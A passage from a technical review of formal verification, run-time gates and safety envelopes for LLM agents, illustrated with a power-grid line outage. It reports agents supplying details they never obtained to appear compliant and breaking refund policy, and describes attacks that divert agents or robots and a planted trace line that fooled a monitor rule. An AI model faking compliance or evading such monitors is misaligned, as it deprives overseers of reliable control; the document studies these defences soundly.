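A proof covers a formal description, so its value depends on how well that description matches the agent. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues had a language model translate plans from ordinary language into formal descriptions. They then used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for a violation of a temporal-logic formula. The formula was the plan's goal, such as "eventually, all these facts are true".

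On a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems, GPT-5's translations led to the correct verdict on 95.9% of plans, with an F1 score of 96.3%. (F1 combines the share of accepted plans that are valid with the share of valid plans that are accepted.) These figures exclude the 6.9% of cases where translation errors prevented a verdict. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6% of the time and took about a third as long.

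Most of the extra errors were rejections of good plans. Of the plans each method accepted, 99.4% were valid with the model checker and 99.7% without it. Some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully matching the original plan, which is more worrying for safety because an exhaustive search of the wrong model proves nothing about the plan. A grid operator could avoid much of this risk by having engineers write the description of the tools and lines once, so the language model supplies only the sequence of calls.

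Another approach is to extract the description from the agent's own software. Many developers build agents as workflow graphs, in which each node is a model call, a tool, a branch or a human approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts these graphs from four common frameworks and checks every path without running the agent.

Some of Agentproof's checks look for structural faults, such as a dead end or a loop with no exit. Another can test whether a human must approve a sensitive tool call. It deletes all the human nodes from the graph and looks for a path from the start to the tool. If one remains, the agent can reach the tool without approval. To check a rule about the order of events, Agentproof converts it into a small state machine that tracks how far the rule has progressed, then explores every combination of graph node and machine state. A graph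 of 12 nodes and a rule with two states give at most 24 combinations.

Xavier and colleagues tried this on 18 workflows. Five had structural faults and ten had no human approval step. They wrote the workflows themselves and included known faults, so these numbers don't show how common such faults are. Agentproof also found that one workflow lacked a review step, which ten random runs had not revealed. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

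Agentproof is fast because it ignores the data, including values such as 240 MW and 190 MW. It assumes that the agent can take any branch, so it may flag a path that could never occur. Its rule language has no direct way to require that one call come before another, and its sample rule for software deployment requires approval at some point after the deployment. Its method for recognizing human nodes is also fragile because, for one framework, it depends on whether the node's name contains "human".

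Engineers can also verify the filter that allows or blocks each action at run time, rather than the plan. In *VeriGuard* (2025), by Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, a language model writes this filter as a Python policy function, along with its preconditions and postconditions. The system tests the function, and a verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that it meets those conditions for every permitted input.

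On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the average attack success rate from 51.9% to 0%, while the agent's task success rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. In a test of access to intensive-care databases, it judged every request correctly. The proof added little to these scores, since attack success had already reached 0% before the verification step. A language model that only judged each action also stopped every attack, although task success fell to 40.2%.

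The proof also doesn't cover the language model that reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. Suppose a verified function allows `open_line(A)` only if the flow is at most 200 MW. If the language model passes it the ordered flow of 190 MW when the measured flow is 240 MW, the function behaves as proved and approves the call. On a grid, ordinary software should take the flow value directly from the meter.

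### Limits and replies

Many agents choose each step only after seeing the last result, so there is no complete plan to verify at the start. One approach is to verify again whenever the plan changes. SOTERIA writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, with a median planning time of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds depending on the model. This raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. For a planned line outage, a few seconds and less than a dollar are easy to accept. VeriGuard does not need a complete plan, because its policy function applies to whatever action the agent proposes.

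Long plans are harder to verify because each branch multiplies the number of routes. Ten yes-or-no branches in a row produce 1,024 routes. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while some software tasks take hundreds. Splitting a plan into sub-plans helps because the main proof uses only their contracts. SOTERIA rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, which rules out a loop. A grid plan may need one, because waiting for the flow to fall means reading the meter repeatedly. The team can put the loop inside a tool such as `wait_for_flow`, but the proof then depends on the tool meeting its contract.

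A false contract can invalidate the whole proof. Writing contracts for hundreds of tools is slow, so Babu and Iyer tested whether language models could infer them. They used the contracts to decide which tool to show an agent at each step. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation, the correct next tool was visible in 84.1% of steps. In one example, the documentation described a calendar search as returning a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of a particular event. When the model was also given records of the tools in use, the correct tool was visible in 100% of steps.

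All 100 tools were synthetic, and the records came mainly from successful runs, which show what a tool does but provide little evidence of when it is dangerous. If operators have only opened line A at low flow, their logs contain no example of the overload that the precondition has to prevent, so an engineer still has to derive the precondition from the physics.

Software can catch some false contracts by checking what each tool returns. *ToolGate* (2026) checks every result against the tool's postcondition before using it to update the agent's recorded state. SOTERIA stops the run if a postcondition fails, because its proof assumed that the postcondition would hold. These checks would catch an `open_line` call that returns "A still in service" but miss a `set_flow` call that returns "190 MW" while the generators are still ramping down. They also happen only after the tool has acted.

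Finally, the solver may not finish, because the logic in these obligations can be too hard to solve automatically. He and colleagues stop Dafny after ten seconds per state. A timeout doesn't show whether the plan is safe. If the retries run out, SOTERIA by default continues with the best partly verified plan, warns the agent about the unproved rules and relies on the monitor. That may be acceptable for an airline refund, but on a grid the monitor might block an unsafe call only after earlier actions have left no safe way to continue.

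SOTERIA also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls those plans contain. Grid operators would do better to use a rule like this and treat a timeout as a rejection. The agent could then try a simpler plan or pass the task to an engineer while all three lines are still in service.

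## Checking each action at run time

An agent can depart from a verified plan, and many agents never write a complete plan. A gate works in both cases because it checks each tool call just before the call runs.

### A gate's decision, step by step

Suppose the agent reads a flow of 240 MW and orders a cut to 190 MW, and the generators reduce the flow by 10 MW a minute. Two minutes later, the agent proposes `open_line(A)`. The gate then does the following:

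1. It takes the trace so far, which contains the first reading and the order to cut.
2. It adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace without running it.
3. It fetches the current values that the rules mention. The meter shows 220 MW, and B and C are in service.
4. It evaluates every rule on the extended trace. The rule for opening A requires at most 200 MW, so the call fails.
5. It chooses a response.

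The gate allows a call that passes every rule. Because this call does not, the gate can block it and tell the model why, substitute a call that complies, such as `wait_for_flow(200)`, or escalate the decision to an operator. Two minutes later the flow reaches 200 MW, and the same call passes.

For the third step, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that records each call's tool, arguments and output, along with the relevant state just before the call. Agent-C gets this state through small read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.

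Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the state between the check and the action. That is reasonable for a simulated shop, but demand on a grid changes by itself. If the flow can rise by 10 MW a minute and the breaker takes 30 seconds to respond, the gate must require a flow of at most 195 MW at the time of the check to keep it within 200 MW when the line opens.

### What a gate can enforce

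Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a run and stop it.

A run-time monitor has to decide from a finite trace. It should stop a run only if no continuation would be acceptable, because otherwise it would also stop runs that were going to turn out well. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are properties whose violations always happen at an identifiable point. A violation of a goal such as "line A is eventually out of service" has no such point. A gate can refuse bad calls for as long as the agent makes them, but the task gets finished only if the agent proposes good ones.

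A gate can't enforce every safety property either, because it controls only the agent's calls. It can refuse `open_line(A)` at 220 MW, but it can't stop a rise in demand from overloading B and C an hour after A opened. To prevent that overload, it would have to predict the physical effects of opening A before allowing the call.

Agent-C can handle some rules about later actions, such as a rule that the agent must close every file it opens. When the agent proposes to open a file, a logic solver checks whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. The agent could still close the file later, so Agent-C allows the call. If the agent then tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error but doesn't close the file itself.

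The solver also checks only whether the rules permit a continuation, not whether it would work. If a rule said that breaker A must return to service after maintenance, the gate would let the agent open A even if it were too worn to close again.

### AgentSpec and Agent-C

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a simple format for run-time rules. Each rule has a trigger (such as a financial transaction), a predicate (such as an amount above a threshold) and an enforcement action (such as asking the user to confirm or making the model re-examine its decision). A grid rule could have `open_line` as the trigger, "flow above 200 MW" as the predicate and "block" as the enforcement action.

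According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by household agents. Driving agents using it complied with every rule. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

Agent-C's rules can relate a tool call to earlier calls and to the tools' data. In one example, a shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, but a customer who paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions contained the policy. Agent-C checked the account against the order's payment record and rejected the call, and the agent passed the case to a human.

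Agent-C also steers the model towards a compliant call. With an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are available, it generates the tool's name and then the arguments one by one. The solver checks the finished call, and if the call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back to the tool's name and samples again. Commercial providers don't expose enough of the probabilities for this, so Agent-C resends the whole prompt to their models and checks the new answer. After a set number of failures, it issues a harmless call that records an error message, which the model receives on its next turn.

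Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof holds whatever the model generates, but it assumes that the rules and the state information are correct.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. The table compares it with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, which uses a language model to check each call against a written policy. The last column counts only tasks that the agent completed while following the policy.

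| Safeguard | Conformance to policy, average for open-weight models | Retail tasks completed within policy, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Stronger models gained less because they had fewer violations to correct. Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance from 77.4% to 100% and the share of tasks it completed within policy from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and completion within policy from 66.1% to 70.6%. In 34 further tasks where the user pursued a forbidden goal, no agent with Agent-C did the harm the user wanted.

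As with SOTERIA, the gate enforces the policy used to score conformance, so a score of 100% was almost guaranteed. The rise in completed tasks is more informative because the design does not guarantee it.

### Forecasting a violation

A rule that triggers only when a violation occurs may trigger too late. For example, a household robot may leave a pan on the stove to fetch a parcel, and each step looks harmless until the pan boils dry. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates the probability that the run will stay safe, so that it can intervene earlier.

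ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and uses these counts to build a Markov model, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. At run time, it looks up the current state and intervenes if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold.

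Suppose line A is out of service and the flow is just under 200 MW. In past runs, each minute there was a 5% chance that the flow went over 200 MW, a 20% chance that the crew finished and returned A to service, and a 75% chance that nothing changed. The overload comes first with probability 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, so the chance of staying safe is 80%. The monitor would intervene if its threshold were 90%, but not if it were 70%.

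Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. Depending on the mode, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt and lets the agent continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
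| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting removed 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the completed tasks. Warnings, which the model can ignore, kept most of the completed tasks but left one run in seven unsafe.

ProbGuard gave warning before every violation in seven simulated driving scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But at the threshold that produced this figure, it raised false alarms in all of the safe scenarios. At the only tested threshold without false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and a hundredth of a second is too short to be useful. The driving software, Apollo, doesn't use a language model, so this test provides little evidence about LLM agents.

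ProbGuard has a theoretical bound on the error of its forecasts, but the experiments used too little data for the bound to apply. Wang and Wei learned each model from 30 runs. They calculated that forecasts within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, need at least 185 runs for driving and at least 530 for the household tasks. An error of 10 points would still be far too large for a grid that has to keep the chance of an overload below 0.1%. The bound also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If they omit whether line B is in service, more data won't correct the forecast.

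A forecast is therefore better suited to early warnings than to final decisions. Dantas and colleagues suggest using forecasts to alert people in good time and hard rules to block the most severe violations.

### Probabilistic contracts

ProbGuard estimates one probability for the whole run. Bensalem and colleagues propose giving each layer of checks its own probability, using a probabilistic assume–guarantee contract. Under this contract, if an assumption holds, the layer meets its guarantee with a given probability. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

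In their care-robot example, the layers for policy, environment and physical movement succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. These figures are illustrative. The probability that all three guarantees hold depends on how the failures overlap:

- **Overlap unknown.** In the worst case, the failures never coincide and simply add up to 5% + 10% + 8% = 23%. The system is then safe at least 77% of the time.
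- **Independent failures.** Multiplying the three success rates gives 78.7%.
- **Each layer measured on what the earlier layers let through.** The later layers might now succeed 94% and 96% of the time, because the first has already removed some difficult plans. The product is 95% × 94% × 96%, or 85.7%.

The last calculation doesn't assume independence, but it needs the most data. The paper also gives a formula that adds the overlap between pairs of failures to the worst case, and wrongly presents the result, 83.0%, as a lower bound. It is an upper bound, because the formula leaves out the chance that all three layers fail together. The exact value for the same figures is 82.6%.

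A contract that holds 85.7% of the time fails in one run out of seven, whereas a proof about a gate covers every possible call. The team also has to re-estimate the contract's probabilities whenever the model changes.

Estimating the failure rates is hard because each step of an agent depends on the previous ones, and because layers that use the same language model may fail together. Bensalem and colleagues know of no statistical method that handles both problems, and they call their bounds a target for certification rather than certificates ready for use. The estimates also require many tests. If the overlap between the layers' failures is unknown, showing that a three-layer system is safe in 99.9% of runs means showing that the three failure rates total at most 0.1%. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 9,000 tests of each layer without a failure, even if the tests are independent.

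Contracts are still useful for questions that no proof can answer, such as whether a plan reflects what the caregiver meant.

### What the trace has to record

A gate can apply a rule only if the trace contains the facts the rule mentions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded runs through a monitor, without running any agent.

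The runs came mainly from two security benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers plant text in emails or web pages to divert the agent from its task. In STAC, attacks consist of tool calls that each look harmless. MonPoly, an existing monitor, checked the runs against temporal-logic rules that can also compare data values and measure elapsed time. Five general rules required approval before the agent deleted something, disabled a protection, made a payment, sent data out or changed a device's settings.

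| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks (483) | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (1,931) | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o (123) | 29.3% |

Two other monitors gave identical results on STAC, so the errors don't come from a faulty monitor. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. The test was a replay, so it can't show what the agents would have done after a block.

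The rules raise too many false alarms to be used for automatic blocking. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2.4% of the runs that triggered a rule would contain one. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks but also in 79.2% of harmless runs.

The problem came from the traces rather than the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo traces records an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" had the same effect as flagging every payment, and a list of keywords would have worked as well. Better record-keeping alone would not fix this, because AgentDojo's user sends a single message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the policy requires agents to ask first, 52.5% of 1,980 traces contain the user's permission before the agent changes any data.

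Rules worked better when the trace had the facts they needed. One rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But this rule depends on records that an attacker may be able to influence. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the trace that looked like an account record and named the attacker, 94% of the flagged runs passed. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made, and none of the planted lines worked. Detection and false alarms on ordinary traces stayed the same, so only a test with an attacker reveals the difference between the two versions. The new rule would fail if the attacker controlled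 the lookup tool.

None of the benchmarks records real times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with deadlines. In one example, the same data export passed when the user's consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old.

A grid gate needs the same kinds of information. If the trace contains only "flow: 190 MW", no rule can distinguish a current meter reading from one taken an hour ago or a number the model copied from an email. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, the approval it relies on and the state before and after. Software can record most of these with little overhead when the call happens, but nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

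### The verifier tax

Even a gate that catches most unsafe calls may not lead to safely completed tasks. Sah and colleagues measured this on the same 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model's calls run immediately.
- **Triad:** the model plans, then proposes a call, and then acts as a verifier that accepts or rejects the call on general grounds, such as whether the agent has identified the customer.
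- **Triad-Safety:** the same, except that the verifier's prompt also contains the policy rules.

After a rejection, the model received the reason and could try again, up to three attempts in all. The researchers ran every task three times in each set-up, for a total of 2,970 runs. The verifier blocked at most 94.1% of non-compliant calls, with GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. The table shows the safe success rate, with the overall success rate in brackets.

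| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% (22.7%) | 0.7% (25.3%) | 0.0% (23.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% (21.2%) | 0.0% (20.0%) | 0.6% (21.5%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% (28.7%) | 5.3% (26.0%) | 4.7% (25.3%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% (4.9%) | 4.4% (5.5%) | 2.9% (5.5%) |

The safe success rate stayed below 5% in every case but one. Agents often only appeared to meet a requirement, by supplying details they had never obtained. A separate audit script found violations of this kind in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. This rate is hard to reconcile with a verifier that blocks 94.1% of non-compliant calls, unless the verifier and the script counted different things as violations.

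Agents seldom recovered from a rejection, finding no safe alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. Sah and colleagues also let GPT-OSS-20B continue for up to 80 turns on the retail tasks, but its overall success rate stopped rising at 30 turns and its safe success rate stayed near zero.

The "tax" in the paper's title is the extra computation. The set-ups with a verifier called the model 1.6 to 2.2 times as often and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The safe success rate was just as low without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B it was slightly higher with one. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that enforcement reduces this rate, though Dantas and colleagues list the study as evidence for it. They rate the certainty of that evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

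After three rejections in a row, the software ran the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting them as failures barely changes the results. The same behavior would be unacceptable on a grid, where a gate on a breaker has to keep the line closed when the attempts run out.

### Why Agent-C's agents completed more tasks

Kamath and colleagues used the same two sets of tasks and found that enforcement increased the number of tasks completed within policy. SOTERIA, which gives the agent a verified plan to return to after an action is blocked, had a similar effect. These results may differ from Triad's because both systems help the agent find a compliant action, while the Triad verifier only criticises, but the studies also differ in several other ways.

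The two studies tested very different models. Without any safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.8% of tasks within policy in one study, while GPT-OSS-20B completed none in the other. They also counted violations differently. Kamath and colleagues scored agents against the policy they had encoded as rules, while the audit by Sah and colleagues also penalised any identifier that the agent hadn't retrieved from the system.

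The quality of the checker may matter most. Agent-C's solver compares each call with the shop's actual records, whereas the Triad verifier is the same small model that proposed the call and has only text to work from. Kamath and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks support this. DynaGuard and AgentSpec both only rejected bad calls in that experiment, yet completion within policy fell from 25.5% to 9.6% with DynaGuard's language model judge and rose to 37.4% with AgentSpec's fixed rules. Blocking therefore doesn't have to reduce safe success if the checks are accurate. Agent-C's further rise to 53.3% may come from its steering or from its rules, which can express more than AgentSpec's.

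For commercial models, the methods differ less than they seem to. Agent-C can't steer GPT-5 while it writes, so its "compliant alternative" is the first acceptable answer it gets by asking again. This works only if the model can produce one. Dantas and colleagues suggest that models may struggle after a block because their training contains few examples of continuing after a refusal, but nobody has tested this.

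To settle the question, researchers would have to change only the response to a bad call and keep the model, rules and scoring the same. On a power grid, engineers could prepare some alternative actions in advance. If the agent orders the cut and then proposes `open_line(A)` while the flow is still 220 MW, the gate can return `wait_for_flow(200)` without querying the model again, then recheck the flow before line A opens.

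## Setting physical safety envelopes

A gate that checks the flow when the agent calls `open_line(A)` can correctly approve the call and still leave the grid in danger, because demand keeps changing after the breaker opens. Engineers handle this by defining a safety envelope, the set of physical states the system must stay within, and using trusted software that can keep it there. They used this method on aircraft and robots long before anyone connected an LLM to a machine.

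### The Simplex architecture

In a Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the system as long as a simpler, verified one could still take over safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three components. The high-performance controller normally runs the system but has no safety guarantee. The safe controller performs a much simpler task, such as stopping the system. A decision module, or safety monitor, selects which one has control.

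In a power grid, the LLM agent would be the high-performance controller, the gate would be the decision module, and the fallback might be a fixed procedure for returning line A to service. *GURU* (2026) describes such a design for engineering and operations, in which a rules engine chooses between learned agents and validated tools such as solvers.

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which keeps F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had saved 13 pilots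 by 2023, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023).

Here the unverified controller was a person, but the method works the same way for software. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller. This is a big advantage with LLMs, because a new model version invalidates earlier test results.

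A gate in front of a model doesn't provide this guarantee by itself. A Simplex system also needs a fallback that works from every state the gate lets the agent reach. Misra and colleagues say that their ADMITBench doesn't provide the guarantee. It separates the LLM from the component that judges its proposals, but it can't switch control to anything else.

### States that are allowed but already lost

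Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in an allowed state because it hasn't hit the wall, but braking can't prevent the crash. A state is therefore safe only if it is allowed and the system can stay within its limits from then on.

To put this in symbols, let x be the current state, u an action, w a disturbance such as a rise in demand, and f(x, u, w) the state that follows. A set S of allowed states is control invariant if:

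for every x in S, there is a u such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every possible w

A shield is a run-time component that enforces such a set. In state x, it allows an action u only if f(x, u, w) is in S for every w. This ensures that the next state is within the limits and that a safe action will be available there, because every state in S has one. If the system starts in S and the model f is right, the system never leaves S.

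Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute S with a standard method. It starts with all the allowed states, discards any state where every available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more states drop out. For a robot or other system with continuous motion, they first divide the possible states into cells and assume the worst case within each cell. The resulting envelope is proved safe for the model, though it may exclude some states that are actually safe.

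### Why a one-step check is not enough

Suppose a crew is working on line A and needs four minutes to get clear before the line's breaker can close. Demand can raise the flow by up to 15 MW a minute, and the generators can lower it by 10 MW a minute. The fallback is to call the crew off, cut the flow as fast as possible and close the breaker after four minutes. We assume operators can keep the grid within its limits once all three lines are in service and at most 200 MW is flowing.

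With A open and 200 MW flowing, B and C carry exactly 100 MW each, so a one-step check allows the agent to open A. But if demand then rises at its fastest rate, the flow grows by 5 MW a minute even with the fallback running. B and C go over their limit in the first minute and reach 110 MW each by the time A can close, and the agent can do nothing to prevent this.

We can work backwards to find out when it does have one. The flow can be at most 200 MW when A is ready to close, so it can be at most 195 MW one minute earlier and 180 MW four minutes earlier. The fallback therefore has to start at 180 MW or less. If the gate makes a decision once a minute, the flow could rise by 15 MW before the fallback starts, so the agent may open A only when the flow is 165 MW or less.

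| Fastest rise in demand per minute | Highest flow at which the fallback still works | Highest flow at which the agent may open A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| 10 MW | 200 MW | 190 MW |
| 15 MW | 180 MW | 165 MW |
| 20 MW | 160 MW | 140 MW |

A one-step check that ignores demand would use 200 MW in every row. The cut-first plan, which opens A at 190 MW, is safe only if demand rises by no more than 10 MW a minute.

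The two rules are easy to satisfy separately but conflict at 200 MW. The crew's presence prevents the gate from closing A immediately, and the line limits prevent it from waiting for the crew to leave. Corsi and colleagues show that two shields can each guarantee a safe action and still leave none when combined. Their method keeps only the actions that both shields allow, removes the states with no action left, and repeats these steps. A robot can use this method to combine shields as it finds obstacles, having prepared one for each possible obstacle in advance. This was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time.

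The robot also treats everything beyond the range of its sensors as unsafe, so it never moves into a place where an unseen obstacle could trap it. A grid gate could similarly treat any line of unknown status as out of service.

### Envelopes on real machines

Working backwards through every state takes too long for a complicated machine such as an aircraft. An alternative is to simulate the fallback from the current state and check whether it succeeds. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this on a modified F-16. Their software considers a state safe if a fallback manoeuvre starting there would stay within the limits and return the aircraft to a normal condition such as level flight. As the aircraft approaches the edge of the envelope, the software gradually blends the fallback's commands into the pilot's.

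In 14 scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, location and g-force, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. The proof of the envelope applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and the flights are evidence that the model was accurate enough in those scenarios. On a power grid, blending would work for a generator's output but not for a breaker, which is either open or closed.

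Nesti and colleagues used an estimated envelope to protect a pendulum that a neural network balances upright. The envelope approximates the region from which a simple controller can recover, and each state has an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge. The simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls to 0.1, which keeps control from switching rapidly between the two. The simple controller also takes over if the network responds too late, which is useful when a slow language model is in control.

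Strictly, the monitor should check the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues checked the current state instead, partly to save computing time. They saw no failure, and simulated tests along the edge of the region found no errors, but they acknowledge that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any switching threshold derived from tests.

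### TwinGridShield

TwinGridShield, which Rafy introduced in August 2026, checks a power-grid agent's commands against a physical model. The agent can propose only four typed commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the demand at one point, or do nothing.

If a command is well formed, the gate runs a DC power flow on a digital twin, here a copy of the grid's current state with the command applied. This simplified calculation covers active power, measured in MW, but not voltage limits. The flow on a line between points i and j is:

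flow = b × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here b is a property of the line, and θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each end. The software finds the angles at which the power entering every point equals the power leaving it. Three identical parallel lines have the same b and the same angles, so they share the flow equally.

The predicted state is safe if the grid is still connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and the disconnected demand stays within set budgets. The release rule is:

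release = (command is well formed) and (predicted next state is safe)

If either condition fails, the gate sends no command, lists the violated limits and refers the decision to an operator or a separately certified controller. Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside the encoded limits, under three assumptions:

1. Every request to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
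3. The model exactly predicts every quantity that the limits refer to.

Software engineers can try to make the first two assumptions true, but no model of a real grid is exact. The result also covers only one step. The limits define the allowed states, not an invariant set, so the rule would release `open_line(A)` at 200 MW no matter how fast demand could rise.

Rafy tested the gate on a standard grid with 14 connection points and 20 branches. A random source, not an LLM, proposed the commands. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time in 500 simulated attacks, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an attacker could mislead a real model. A schema and range check let through 421 unsafe commands. The gate released none of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the text released 210.

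Rafy used the same model, grid data and limits to label commands as unsafe and to decide which to release, so any correct implementation of the rule would also have scored zero. The test therefore shows that the program conforms to its own model, but not that the model matches a grid.

In a second, more informative experiment, the gate kept its original data, but Rafy changed the simulated grid used to judge the commands. The table shows the unsafe-approval rate, the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate approved.

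| Size of the error | Demand differs from the reading by up to this much | True line ratings are this much below the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand partly cancel because some readings are too high and others too low, but the rating errors all make the grid look stronger than it is. In the three-line example, if the true limit is 80 MW instead of 100 MW, the gate will open line A at a demand of 190 MW. The two remaining lines will then carry 95 MW each, and both will be overloaded.

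### RoboGuard

An engineer can write a line's limit as a number, but many dangers around a robot depend on what is nearby. RoboGuard (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*) therefore has a language model write the safety envelope.

The designers supply general rules, such as "do not harm humans". A second LLM, which never sees the user's messages, uses these rules and the robot's current map to write temporal-logic formulas about where the robot may go and what it may do. Ordinary software then checks each plan from the robot's main LLM against the formulas and replaces any plan that violates them.

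Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan satisfies the formulas, whatever the main LLM proposed. This guarantees that the envelope is enforced, but the envelope is only a language model's judgement of what is dangerous.

Simulated tests of RoboGuard used attacks meant to trick a robot with a GPT-4o planner into seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. The most effective attack worked 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could also see the robot's map and the guard's internal state, 5.2% of attacks worked. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all its safe tasks.

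The remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. In some cases, for example, the second LLM had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When it had to write the formulas without reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

On a physical robot, RoboGuard stopped the attacks for all 35 harmful requests. Even if the trials were independent, 35 without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 8%, so the result doesn't show that the real robot was safer than the simulated one.

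RoboGuard treats unknown space differently from the shield by Corsi and colleagues. In one test, the robot was ordered to find a person and collide with them. Its map contained no people at first, so the guard let it explore and added a rule only when the robot found someone. A slow robot can still stop at that point, but a fast vehicle might already be too close to stop.

### Looking several steps ahead

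*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the envelope to cover whether a car can still complete its task. A car can drive safely and still fail its task by skipping a required checkpoint or choosing a route that uses up its fuel.

The monitor simulates each high-level command for a fixed number of steps. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command, and the car slows down and follows its lane. This envelope is estimated rather than proven, and a simulation of a few steps can't show that the car can stay safe afterward.

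In 108 simulated drives with faulty commands, the monitor raised the share of successful missions from 44% to 73%. A Simplex monitor that considered only driving safety left it at 44% and detected none of the mission faults. Looking further ahead helped up to a point:

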